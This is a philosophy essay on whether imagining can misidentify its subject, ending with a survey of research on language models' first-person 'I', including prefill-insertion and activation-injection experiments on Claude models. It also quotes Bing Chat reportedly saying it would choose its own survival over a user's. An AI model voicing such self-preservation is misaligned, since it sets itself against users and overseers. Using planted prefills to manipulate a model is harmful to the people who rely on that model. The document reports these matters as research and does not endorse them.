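All these arguments presuppose that we know what misidentification is. In *Three Questions About Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*, Merlo argues that Recanati's definition is wrong. As Merlo reads the definition, someone who judges that a is F commits the error only if she wrongly believes she has grounds for thinking so.

In Merlo's counterexample, an onlooker sees a man who looks remarkably like Paul McCartney crossing the street and judges that Paul McCartney is crossing the street. This is a clear case of misidentification. But Merlo points out that the onlooker needn't have any beliefs about his own grounds. If he did believe that his grounds were good, he would be right, because the man looks just like McCartney.

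Recanati can answer most of this by being stricter about the word "grounds". Merlo counts as grounds anything that makes a belief reasonable. In the lottery example, though, Recanati says that general grounds yield grounds about a particular person only if the thinker is right that they apply to that person. By that standard, seeing the lookalike gives the onlooker grounds for a belief about the lookalike but none for a belief about McCartney. Recanati could also drop the extra belief about one's own grounds and say only that the onlooker takes McCartney to be the man he sees. He would then need to reword the definition that includes this belief, but not his definition of *immunity*, which requires only that no identity premise be among the immediate grounds.

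Merlo also tests Pryor's definitions, and two of his examples bear more directly on imagining. In one, a trustworthy friend tells someone that Al Pacino and Harrison Ford are the same person, and that Harrison Ford starred in *The Lion King*. The listener concludes that Pacino starred in it. He has relied on a false identity, but Merlo denies that this is misidentification, because being wrong only about who is F requires being right that someone is F. Merlo holds that nobody starred in the film, since it is a cartoon, so there is no star whom the listener could have mistaken for Pacino.

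By this test, the woman in the armchair cannot misidentify a real drowning person, because nobody is drowning and she doesn't think anybody is. She can be right that someone drowns only in what she imagines, so the question is whether she could be wrong about who drowns there. This helps Recanati less than it may seem to. The test rules out the same error when someone imagines a wholly fictional sailor instead of herself, and it would do so whether or not the content of the imagining left out the person drowning.

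In Merlo's other example, the onlooker sees the lookalike in a red shirt and judges that Paul McCartney is wearing a red shirt. McCartney, miles away, happens to be wearing one. The judgement is therefore true, but it goes wrong in the same way as before. Merlo infers that a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of truth, marks misidentification.

That raises the standard for imagining as well. The woman would have to know who is drowning in what she imagines, not just be right about it. If she has simply decided who it is, it is hard to see how she could be right by luck. But if something besides her decision helps determine whom she is imagining, such as the face in a photograph she is working from, she could be right without knowing.

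## Whether an imagining can be wrong about whom it concerns (2021–2024)

Suppose a woman pictures a man drowning and decides that he is Napoleon. If her decision settles who he is, as Recanati's own remark about stipulation implies, her explicit identification is as safe from error as the implicit reference to the self in Vendler's imagined swim. That would largely undermine Recanati's contrast between a self that can't be misidentified and identifications that can be wrong.

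A further worry is that immunity to error through misidentification is only interesting in something that can be mistaken. If imaginings can't be mistaken at all, they are only trivially immune to this kind of error.

### Three reasons why nobody is misidentified

Sometimes the mode of a mental state fixes whom it concerns. For example, a man who feels that his legs are crossed can't choose to make that feeling about his neighbour. But on Recanati's account, the mode of an imagining fixes only who is doing the imagining.

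Sometimes the thinker stipulates whom or what an imagining concerns. A man describing a crash over dinner puts down a salt cellar and says "That's the lorry". The salt cellar can't turn out to have been the bus. But he can still get the crash wrong, for example by pushing the salt cellar through a red light when the lorry had stopped. His stipulation protects him only from a mistake about which vehicle he is representing.

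An imagining can also be free of mistakes because the thinker makes no factual claim. A woman who idly pictures Napoleon drowning in the Thames isn't wrong about how he died, since she doesn't believe he died that way. This protection is much wider than in the salt cellar case, because it covers where, when and how as well as who. It is also easier to lose. If a lifeguard imagines a swimmer in trouble off a certain beach to work out how long a rescue would take, he can be wrong about the current, though he has still decided who the swimmer is.

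If imaginings were immune to error through misidentification only because imagining involves no claims, the immunity of the implicit self would be trivial. So it matters whether an imagining can be incorrect, and what would make it incorrect.

### The dollhouse and the burning college

Ordinary cases suggest that an imagining can be wrong. Paul has bought his daughter Mia a dollhouse as big as a bicycle for her birthday. The night before, he pictures her opening it and looking thrilled. But Mia was hoping for a bicycle, and the size of the parcel makes her think she is getting one, so she is bitterly disappointed when she opens it. Paul seems to have imagined the morning wrongly, and philosophers who discuss such cases call this a prediction error.

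They call the other kind a misidentification error. John, a new recruit to the Oxfordshire fire brigade, is on a tour of the university. The guide points at Hertford College in Catte Street, but John can't hear him. He overhears somebody mention New College and assumes that the building in front of them is New College. A week later, his boss asks where the team should go if New College is on fire. John imagines a fire at the building he saw on the tour and answers "Catte Street".

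John's *answer* is a standard case of error through misidentification. He knows that a certain building is in Catte Street, falsely believes that it is New College, and concludes that New College is in Catte Street. It is less clear that his *imagining* contains the same error. That depends on what an imagining must match to be correct, and there are at least four accounts of this.

On the possibility view, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo seems to hold, people imagine that whatever their mental image depicts is possible. Paul's imagining is then correct, because Mia could have been thrilled. The view also implies that the image alone determines what someone imagines. This seems wrong, because someone can use the same image of a suitcase in a room to imagine a suitcase or to imagine a suitcase with a cat hidden behind it. Nor does the view leave room for stipulating whom or what an imagining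 is about. If John's image depicts Hertford College, he has correctly imagined that Hertford College might burn and hasn't imagined New College at all.

The world view avoids the problem about the cat by counting an imagining as correct if what the person is trying to imagine is true in the possible world he visualises. Kendall Walton's remark that imagining "aims at the fictional as belief aims at the true" suggests a similar view. But on this view Paul has made no mistake, because Mia does open her present in the world he visualises. John has not clearly made one either, because both colleges may be on fire in the world he visualises. This account comes closest to the thought that the drowning man is Napoleon because the woman says so, but it also rules out nearly every other mistake she could make.

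Noordhof has defended a version of the action view, on which imagining is something people do, and they succeed if they produce an image that matches what they intended to imagine. On this view, John fails because he intended an image of New College but produced one of Hertford College, while Paul succeeds because he pictured Mia opening her present, as he intended.

The action view is the only one of these three accounts that clearly allows an imagining to be wrong about whom it concerns. Suppose the woman in the armchair sets out to picture Napoleon but unknowingly calls up a face from a mislabelled portrait of Wellington. On the action view, she has failed. But this assumes that the portrait makes her image an image *of* Wellington, whatever she intended. Someone who thinks her intention determines whom she pictures will say that she has pictured Napoleon with the wrong face.

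### What it would be like to see it

The counterfactual view tries to account for both kinds of error. It starts from the idea that imagining something in images is a kind of guess about what it would be like to perceive it. If a person S tries to imagine that p, and has a mental image i as a result, then what S imagines is this:

If S perceived that p, having that perception would be, for S, like having i.

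Paul's guess is wrong because when he sees Mia open her present, the scene is nothing like what he pictured. John's is wrong because if he saw New College on fire, the building would look different from the one he pictured.

The conditional counts as true only if there is a possible world in which S perceives that p and has an experience like i, and S also has such an experience in every other world that is at least as close to the actual world and in which S perceives that p. So it is false whenever nobody could perceive that p. This is deliberate, because if someone tries to imagine that water isn't H₂O, it seems that no image could make the imagining correct.

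Surprisingly, the account still lets stipulation determine whom or what an imagining is about. John's intention supplies the "if" part of the conditional, so he is imagining New College and is wrong only about what it looks like. The woman with the portrait is imagining Napoleon, but with Wellington's nose. Each mistake stems from a false belief of the form "a is b", as in error through misidentification, but the mistake in the imagining concerns appearance rather than identity. The name "misidentification error" is therefore a little misleading here.

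The same account can also apply to imagining drowning from the inside, although its main examples concern vision. The woman imagines that if she were drowning, it would feel like *this*. She may be wrong, perhaps because she imagines shouting and thrashing when she would be silent. But she can't be wrong about who would be drowning, because that is part of what she set out to imagine.

This answers the worry about sneezes. Her imagining can be incorrect, so it is informative to say that it can't be incorrect about whom it concerns. But this doesn't support Recanati's explanation. On the counterfactual view, the imaginer is always part of the content, at least as the person who would have the experience, so she is immune to misidentification even though the content represents her.

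The view does less well with imagining being someone else. If the woman is trying to imagine "I am Napoleon," then the "if" part is impossible, and her imagining is incorrect whatever images she has. A historian who has spent years on Napoleon's letters would imagine being him no more correctly than a child playing at being Napoleon. A defender could say that the historian is guessing what it would be like to have the experience Napoleon had at Austerlitz. That seems closer to the truth, but she could do that without imagining that she is identical with him.

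Involuntary images raise a different problem, because no intention determines whom they concern. The natural extension of the view is that the person's interpretation of the image determines this instead. If a lecturer marking essays finds himself picturing a friend in a pub, the image is of his friend because he takes it to be.

But interpreting an image doesn't seem to settle whom it concerns in the way that deciding whom to imagine does. A woman's face might come to a widower while he is washing up. He takes it for his wife's, then realises that it is her sister's, from a photograph on the stairs. He would naturally say that he had been wrong about whose face it was. If he had instead decided to picture his wife and got her sister's features, he would be more likely to say that he had forgotten what his wife looked like. So the immunity that comes from stipulation probably doesn't extend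 to everything people imagine.

### Is there an identity in the Napoleon case?

Weber (2023), in *A Puzzle About First-Person Imagination*, argues that people who imagine being Napoleon don't imagine an identity between themselves and him. If that's right, they might not need to stipulate one.

His evidence is mostly introspective. When he imagines being Napoleon alone in a room, there is one person in the room. He doesn't picture himself with Napoleon's features added, or Napoleon with some of his own, and he doesn't lay a picture of himself over a picture of Napoleon to show that the two are one man. He can also imagine this while explicitly assuming that he is not Napoleon. If he were imagining that they were identical, he ought to notice that this is impossible, but nothing about the exercise seems impossible to him.

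If Weber is right, "I am Napoleon" isn't a separate premise in what the woman imagines, although it was one when Recanati's four-step chain was applied to her. Her imagining then contains no identity that could be true, false or stipulated.

Weber's evidence from the picture is weak. The suitcase example shows that people can imagine things their image doesn't display, such as a hidden cat, so he could also be imagining an identity that the picture doesn't show. His observation that he isn't troubled by any impossibility is better evidence. It is hard to see how he could imagine that two people he knows to be distinct are identical without finding it odd.

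Weber's own account uses Lewis's centred worlds, with a time added to the person and the world:

{⟨i, t, w⟩ : i = Napoleon at t in w}

Each imaginer ascribes this same content to herself in imagination, and Weber says that this is why the imagining is about her. Her imagining is satisfied only if she has the property she imagines having, just as her desire to be happy is satisfied only if *she* is happy.

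Recanati had objected to a theory of this type that nobody could even pretend to ascribe to herself a property she could not possibly have. Weber replies by distinguishing two kinds of impossible thought. "I am happy and not happy" is a transparent impossibility, since it is true of nobody in any world, and a thinker can work this out without knowing anything about herself. "I am Napoleon" is an opaque impossibility. It is true of Napoleon, so a person needs to know who she is to see that it can't be true of her.

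A rational person can have a thought that is impossible in the opaque way if she doesn't know who she is, or if she sets that knowledge aside. Weber compares this to supposing that he was swapped at birth and that his parents are Chuck Norris and Sarah Silverman. If people could not have had different parents, as Saul Kripke argued, this could not be true of Weber, but it isn't irrational for him to suppose it.

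Weber thinks Recanati is wrong to say that the woman ascribes what she imagines to Napoleon instead of herself, because this leaves out what makes the imagining first-personal. Recanati explains its first-personal character by saying that she simulates Napoleon's own first-person states. Weber answers that someone could picture Napoleon from a hillside, imagine that he is thinking "I will win the battle", and even simulate that thought to make the scene more vivid, while still regarding Napoleon as somebody else.

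He adds a dilemma in a footnote. If the imagining concerns Napoleon but the imaginer doesn't think of him in any particular way, Recanati needs a basic, unexplained relation of reference to every person anyone might imagine being. If she does, that way of thinking belongs in the content, and Napoleon is no longer implicit. Recanati had a similar problem with Torre's amnesiac skier, Lindsey, who seemed to need a mental file for the skier on television.

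Weber is concerned with whether such imaginings are coherent, but his view also has a consequence for misidentification. If every first-person imagining concerns the imaginer, then the mode fixes the subject in imagination just as it does in bodily feeling. Recanati had given up this step in the argument for immunity in the case of imagination. Restoring it would make the implicit self immune to misidentification again, without any need for stipulation.

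However, Weber's account of when an imagining is satisfied fits the Napoleon case badly. Suppose a woman imagines being Napoleon at Austerlitz in pouring rain, when the day was actually sunny. She has surely got something wrong about Napoleon's day. According to Weber, her imagining is unsatisfied because she isn't Napoleon, and it would still be unsatisfied if she had got the weather right.

He could say that satisfaction and historical accuracy are different matters. But then the question of whom her imagining concerns has two answers. It concerns her in that she takes up the point of view, and it concerns Napoleon in that the details are right only if they match his life. Weber's account seems better on the first, and Recanati's on the second. She hasn't mistaken anybody for Napoleon on either account.

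### Seeing oneself in a memory

Vendler's other exercise, in which he pictures himself in the waves, does put the imaginer in the scene. The figure seems to be him only because he stipulates that it is. One way to check this is to look at similar images from memory, which people are not free to interpret as they like.

Many people have memories in which they see themselves as an onlooker would. These "observer memories" are especially common for childhood and for occasions when people felt self-conscious, such as giving a talk. They can be accurate, but their viewpoint can't be a straightforward record of what the person saw. *Remembering From the Outside* recounts that Sigmund Freud took such memories as evidence that most childhood memories have been "worked over".

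Observer memories seem to threaten the immunity of memory. A man remembers a small boy falling off a swing, seen from across the lawn, and judges "I fell off that swing", but the boy may have been his brother. Jordi Fernández argued in a 2021 article that observer memories don't undermine immunity. Kourken Michaelian replied the same year that they do, and Denis Perrin and Christopher McCarroll looked for a middle position in 2023.

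The disagreement is partly about what such a memory represents. For Vendler, the man's memory includes an experience of *seeing himself* from across the lawn. This is puzzling, because he never had that experience, and it makes his case look very much like that of the man at the mirror. *Remembering From the Outside* proposes instead that nobody occupies the viewpoint. The man remembers his fall, and the scene merely appears as it would from the lawn, much as someone might visualise a tree that nobody is looking at.

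If nobody in the memory is looking at the boy, then nobody in it has to recognise him. That removes one reason for expecting an identity premise, but the boy is still there, and something has to make him the man who is remembering. It seems to depend on where the memory comes from:

- If he fell, and the memory preserves the jolt and the rope burning his hands, then he doesn't rely on the boy's looks. Were he to learn that he never fell, he would have no reason left to think that anyone did.
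- If he watched his brother fall, or saw it in a home film, and now takes the boy for himself, he can sensibly retreat to "Well, some boy fell". He has misidentified his brother as himself.

So whether the judgement is immune depends on its grounds rather than on the onlooker's viewpoint, as it did for Shoemaker's man who remembered a blushing face in a mirror. This favours a middle position, on which some observer memories support immune judgements and others don't.

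It also shows that imagination is special in letting people decide whom an image is about. The man couldn't turn his brother into himself by deciding to. But if he *imagines* a boy falling off a swing, he can decide whether the boy is himself or his brother. If people can't misidentify themselves when they picture themselves from the outside, the reason must be this freedom, not anything peculiar to images of oneself.

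### Which figure feels like oneself

A person may decide that a figure is themselves without feeling that it is. In *Visual Perspectives in Episodic Memory and the Sense of Self*, Lin (2018) approaches this feeling through Thomas Metzinger's notion of a "unit of identification", which is whatever in a person's experience gives rise to the sense "I am this". In ordinary life, people see the world from inside the body they identify with. Lin argues that in observer memories, the visual viewpoint separates from both the sense of who one is and the sense of where one is. She predicts that the sense of where one is stays within the remembered body, but regards this as a question for experiments.

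In *The variety and limits of self-experience and identification in imagination*, Lin and Dranseika (2021) asked people to imagine something from an onlooker's viewpoint, such as running on a deserted beach, and then to say whom they had felt themselves to be. Participants could answer that they felt like the observer outside the scene, the person inside it, both at once, or each in turn, or they could choose "other".

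Lin and Dranseika's *Memory vs. Imagination*, a summary of the study, reports that almost half of the participants felt like the observer, and about a quarter felt like both the observer and the person on the beach at once. Very few felt like only the person on the beach, or switched between the two. Lin and Dranseika conclude that the first-person perspective is a "strong attractor" for identification, and that identification rarely leaves it altogether.

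The result is hard to reconcile with any theory on which a person who pictures herself from outside simply feels that she is the figure in the picture. When someone pictures herself skiing, as seen from the side of the slope, the skier is the person she takes herself to be in Torre's notation. If the study's participants are typical, many people imagining this would feel more like the spectator. Torre can keep his notation, but he has to say that whom one takes oneself to be in an imagining depends on what one means, not on how the imagining feels.

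A woman can stipulate that the runner on the beach is herself, know that she has done so, and still feel as though she is watching. So it doesn't follow that half of the participants were mistaken about who the runner was.

There is also some doubt about what the participants were reporting. "I was the one observing" might describe their actual situation, sitting in a room and picturing a beach, rather than their presence in the imagined scene. If the viewpoint in such imaginings is unoccupied, as *Remembering From the Outside* holds for memory, there would be no observer on the imagined beach. The answer options, as the summary gives them, don't distinguish these possibilities.

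The rarity of switching should also be interpreted with care. *Both sides now*, a study of how people picture future events, found that imagery alternating between first-person and third-person views is slightly more common than third-person imagery. That finding concerns the viewpoint people see from, whereas Lin and Dranseika asked participants whom they felt themselves to be, after instructing them to use an onlooker's view. A person's viewpoint might alternate without any change in her sense of who she is.

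Lin and Dranseika conjecture that people can change whom they identify with more easily in imagination than in memory, because past events constrain memory.

They also report an argument, found in Williams, Ninan and McCarroll, that nobody can imagine *being* Napoleon just by picturing him from the outside, since such images don't "have enough me in them". When people picture themselves from the outside, they often also imagine an inner feeling, such as the effort of running, which connects them with the figure. Stipulation is therefore limited, since a woman can decide that the man she sees in the water is Napoleon, but deciding that she is imagining being him doesn't make it so.

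### When the imaginer means two people at once

Stipulation works for the salt cellar because the man means only one thing by it, but the woman with the mislabelled portrait may mean two. She wants to imagine the death of Napoleon and also the death of the man in the portrait, whose expression interests her. She doesn't notice that she has two intentions because she thinks they are the same man.

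If she learns about the label, she might say "I meant Napoleon, and I gave him the wrong face", or "I was thinking about that man, and I wrongly thought he was Napoleon". In the second case, her remark that she had been imagining Napoleon's death was wrong about whose death she had imagined. It rested on the false identity premise "The man in the portrait is Napoleon", which she had believed but never stipulated.

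The same can happen when she looks at the portrait and imagines being *him*. It can even happen when the person she imagines being is herself. If Lindsey sees a skier on television, doesn't realize that she is that skier, and imagines being the skier, she might wrongly report that she was imagining being someone else, because she picked the skier out by sight.

But when a woman simply imagines drowning, with no thought of being anyone else, she doesn't pick herself out by a face, a name or a place on a screen. She therefore has no second intention that could concern a different person, and her report "I imagined drowning" relies on no identity premise. A narrower version of Recanati's original contrast still holds. An identification with another person can be wrong when the imaginer uses two ways of picking out that person and falsely believes that both pick out the same one.

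## What language models' "I" statements rest on (2023–2026)

A chatbot asked to play a sailor on a sinking ship will write first-person sentences such as "I am drowning", although it has no body. The "I" in these sentences is an in-character "I", the pronoun as it occurs in text that a language model produces while speaking as an assigned character. Whether a person's "I" judgement can be wrong about who it concerns depends on the person's grounds for it. We can similarly ask what in the model or its input led it to write "I". Researchers can also edit a model's internals and see whether its answers change, which they can't do with a person who imagines being someone else.

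### How a chat model comes to write "I"

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

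The software first turns a conversation into a single sequence using a chat template, a fixed format that puts a header before each message to mark its role. A System message usually holds instructions from whoever set up the chatbot, a User message holds what the person typed, and an Assistant message holds the model's reply.

Suppose the System message contains an instruction to play Marta, a sailor whose ship has sunk, and the user asks Marta how she is. The model's input consists of the description of Marta, the question, and a header that opens an Assistant message. In ordinary text, people often begin their answer to such a question with "I", so the model gives "I" a high probability. The software samples "I", and on later passes it may sample "am" and "drowning".

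This procedure doesn't require a separate step to settle whom "I" stands for. The System message has made Marta the likely speaker, and the pronoun follows from that just as the salt water does. But a model may still have some internal record of which messages belong to its own role, and researchers can look for it.

In pretraining, a model becomes a base model by learning to predict a vast collection of text, most of it by and about people. In post-training, developers train the base model further on the Assistant's replies, using sample answers, human preferences or success at tasks.

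### The role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. To make a base model hold a conversation, a developer can give it a short description of a character followed by sample dialogue, laid out like a play script. The most likely continuation is what someone who fits the description would say next, so Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as role-playing a character.

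Shanahan and colleagues explain a chatbot's use of "I" as role play. The training text is full of characters who refer to themselves, nearly all of them humans with bodies, fears and finite lives. A model that continues such dialogue will use the pronoun as those characters do. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". According to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot was playing a character who wanted to survive, and nobody behind the character had that desire.

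Shanahan and colleagues admit that an actor is an imperfect comparison, since an actor knows the part in advance. They use the game of twenty questions instead. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't pick one and stick to it. It produces answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They think the character the chatbot plays is equally unsettled. At any point the model has a distribution over the characters who could have said everything so far, and each new sentence narrows it.

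Even when the character is an AI system, what its "I" stands for may be unsettled. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a user persuading a chatbot that it is under threat. The character might try to save the servers it runs on, all the running copies of the program, or only the copy in this conversation. When they asked ChatGPT about the pronoun in May 2023, it answered that its "I" could mean either the particular instance or ChatGPT as a whole.

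A woman who imagines being Napoleon decides at the start whom she is imagining. On the role-play account, only the prompt can establish at the start which character a chatbot is playing, and it may leave much about that character open.

Shanahan and colleagues said they didn't know how far the account would hold after post-training, and that the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down. This left a considerable gap, because nearly all publicly released chatbots have been through post-training.

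### What post-training does to the characters

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took up that question. They reasoned that developers usually train only the Assistant's lines, so post-training might give the model a different relation to the Assistant than to the other characters it can produce. They looked for this in the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they measured as entropy:

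H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. H is zero if one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each.

In one experiment, five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and every model was then run on all the answers. Each model's average entropy was lowest on its own text. The answers often look alike to a human reader, so one model's unmistakable style doesn't fully explain this result. The base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did not have lower entropy on its post-trained version's text than on the other models' text.

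The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and largest in those with about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also tracked the effect over the training of one model, OLMo-3-32B. After training on sample answers, the model had an advantage on its own text only when that text appeared in an Assistant message. Training on preferences extended the advantage to User messages and to text without any template.

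Two of their experiments concern assigned characters. In one, they told all five models to be the same character, either a pirate or a scientist, and each model still had the lowest entropy on its own text. In the other, they had Llama write as each of eight characters and then read the results as each of the eight. Entropy was lowest when the same character wrote and read the text, and lowest of all when that character was the default Assistant.

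So a model playing a pirate doesn't treat all pirate talk alike, and the default Assistant has a special status among its characters. G. and Lindsey describe this as a shift from simulating a character to enacting one. They also found that post-trained models, unlike base models, have largely fixed the topic of a reply to an open-ended prompt before producing its first word. This somewhat weakens the comparison with twenty questions, though fixing a topic is a much smaller commitment than fixing who is speaking.

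It is less clear that low entropy amounts to *recognising* anything. G. and Lindsey found that a model's output becomes more certain when the incoming text is less surprising, even in base models. A model's own text is bound to be unsurprising to it. Post-training may have strengthened this general tendency without giving the model any representation of the text as its own.

### The same text under three labels

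Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for such a representation more directly in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They prepared 150 short, neutral descriptions containing no "I" or "you" and placed each one in an Assistant message, a User message and a System message, using each model's own chat template. Because the wording stayed the same, any difference in how the model processed the text had to come from the header and its accompanying formatting.

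In this experiment, a model's "own" message is one that the conversation assigns to the model's role, though the model did not generate it. Li and colleagues chose this definition because a chatbot in normal use has no record of what it wrote except the labelled conversation.

A model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Li and colleagues measured the distances between the three versions of a text at each layer. If D_AU is the distance between the Assistant and User versions, and so on, their ratio for the Assistant role is:

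R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

Suppose the User and System versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from each. Then R_A is 0.25, while the ratios for the other two roles are both 1.6. A low R_A means that the User and System versions are much closer to each other than to the Assistant version.

A *self-index* is a difference in a model's internal representations that marks a message as belonging to the model's own role. Li and colleagues count a layer as carrying a self-index if R_A is the lowest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the 75 texts held back for testing. They count a model as having one if at least one layer after the first third carries it. Of 25 models with public weights, 13 had a self-index. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers carried it.

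The label also had lasting effects on how Qwen3.8-27B processed the text. The difference between the Assistant version and the others was 99% as large in the last third of the message as in the first. The difference between the User and System versions fell by half. When Li and colleagues changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text (for example, "hospital" to "school"), only 39% of the resulting difference remained.

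Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message, with the options "You (the AI assistant)", "The user" and "The system". Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for messages in its own role and at most 0.07 for the others. *Source recognition* is a clearer name for this ability than their term, "self-reference", because they tested whether a model can say which messages are its own. They credited a model with this ability if its rate of "you" was at least 0.10 higher for its own messages than for any others.

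Of the 25 models, 13 had a self-index, and seven of those passed. None of the 12 without a self-index passed. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven passing models would have a self-index is the number of ways to choose seven models from 13 divided by the number of ways to choose seven from 25. That is 1,716 / 480,700, or about 0.004.

This calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are versions of Qwen3.8 and two are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true odds are probably less impressive. The pattern held when Li and colleagues changed the thresholds. It also held when they moved the message so that it answered a request from the user, though a partly different set of models then passed. Reasoning in writing before answering didn't help models that had no index. The eight such models that could reason this way claimed at most 8% of their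 own messages.

Source recognition wasn't a by-product of general ability, at least as measured by a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B had no self-index. Li and colleagues conjecture that models acquire a self-index in training that rewards them for keeping their own records apart from the rest of the conversation, but they haven't tested this.

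### Removing and installing the index

A correlation can't show that the models *use* the index to answer, so Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the Assistant version of a text differed most from the User version. They then replaced a message's values along those directions with the values from the other version:

x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the representation being edited, y is the representation of the same text in the other role, and the columns of B are the eight directions. The edit changes x only along those directions. *Removal* gives a message in the model's own role the values of a User message, and *installation* does the reverse.

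They did this with six models, running one of them both with and without written reasoning. The last two columns show how much of the original gap between the two rates each edit closed.

| Model | "You" for its own messages | "You" for User messages | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% |
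| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% |

After removal, no model claimed more than 7% of its own messages. Installation was less reliable, and GLM-5.3-Flash claimed only about 3% of User messages after it. Editing eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 0.15 in any model. After the fitted edits, the models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers.

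So a model's correct answer about who wrote a message depends on how its internal states happen to be set, much as de facto immunity depends on whose nerves connect to whose brain.

The table also shows that a model can pass the "recognition" test while claiming few of its own messages. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed although it claimed only about a quarter of its own.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues had the model play a game, without asking it who had written anything. The system message gave the rules, under which one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. Another message then stated that its writer was the setter. If that message was in the model's own role, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if it was in the user's, the model should guess a number. To play correctly, the model had to use the source of the message to work out which player it was.

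Two models, MiMo and EXAONE, mostly acted as the setter regardless of who had made the announcement. The other models' roles depended on who had made it, and editing the index changed how they played by very different amounts. Under one version of the rules, removing it made gpt-oss-120b give up the setter's role in every game. In Qwen3.8-27B without written reasoning, removing it had no effect, and installing it made the model act as the setter in 5% or 25% of games, depending on the wording of the rules. No edit shifted a model's role in the direction opposite to Li and colleagues' prediction.

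This makes it harder to dismiss the index as a quirk of one multiple-choice question. In at least some models, the index helps determine which role the model plays, and so what its next "I" would be about.

How much the result depends on formatting varies by model. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to Assistant messages but not to those of other roles. When Li and colleagues left the block out and had the model answer without reasoning, its probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. Only nine layers, all in the first fifth of the model, still set the message apart, so by the researchers' criterion the model no longer had a self-index. With written reasoning it did better, still claiming 63% of its messages as its own. The gpt-oss models lost less when Li and colleagues hid the extra tokens in their template, and two other models had a self-index without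 any extra formatting.

Templates normally use the formatting to help mark messages, so it is legitimate for a model to rely on it. But the headline figure for Qwen3.8-27B depends on a label that a developer can remove with one setting.

### Words the model did not write

Li and colleagues counted some messages as the model's own, but no model had generated the messages attributed to it. So if "Who wrote this?" means "Who produced these words?", "you" was never the true answer. The test shows whether a model can read a message's label, but not whether it could tell that the label was wrong.

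Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. A prefill is text that somebody inserts into a model's side of the conversation as if the model had written it. Under their scoring, a model makes a mistake if it claims such text as its own, whereas Li and colleagues would have credited it with recognising its own message.

They began with 1,527 harmless two-option questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven different wordings. Then they planted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 words or so of its answer, or in an earlier message. Finally, they asked the model whether any of the earlier Assistant text had come from somebody else, and it had to answer "me" or "not me".

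Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were. It never denied producing text that it had produced, so its denials were correct, but it usually accepted the planted words as its own. Under Wang and colleagues' strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, which suggests that it had more information about the source of the text than its first answers showed.

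Whether a model attributes planted text to itself also does not always match how it behaves. When the planted text was an earlier message, Opus 4.5 attributed it to itself but returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases. When the planted text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 continued in the planted direction but then labelled the text "not me" in 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affects whether a model disowns the text, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affects whether it departs from the planted direction.

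When shown long records of models repairing software, models claimed some records that weren't theirs and disowned some that were. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a record if the repair had succeeded, as if they had been asked who deserved the credit. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful repairs. In some transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and the answers changed substantially once Wang and colleagues removed the tags.

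In de Vignemont's terms, Opus 4.5 gave false positives when it accepted words that weren't its own, and Opus 4.6 gave false negatives when it disowned its own words. But a wrong answer about authorship isn't enough to establish a misidentification.

### Planting the intention as well

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested how Claude models respond to words inserted into their own answers. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* presented this work in October 2025. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, he asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

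The model could have reached that answer by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether it also drew on its earlier internal states, Lindsey changed those states. He recorded the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. He added this pattern to the model's activity at a point before the planted word.

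With the pattern in place, models were more likely to accept the word as intended, and some produced an explanation of why it had come to mind. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it appeared only at certain layers. When he added the pattern after the planted word instead, he didn't see a similar effect. This makes it unlikely that the pattern simply made "bread" seem like a good answer whenever the model looked back.

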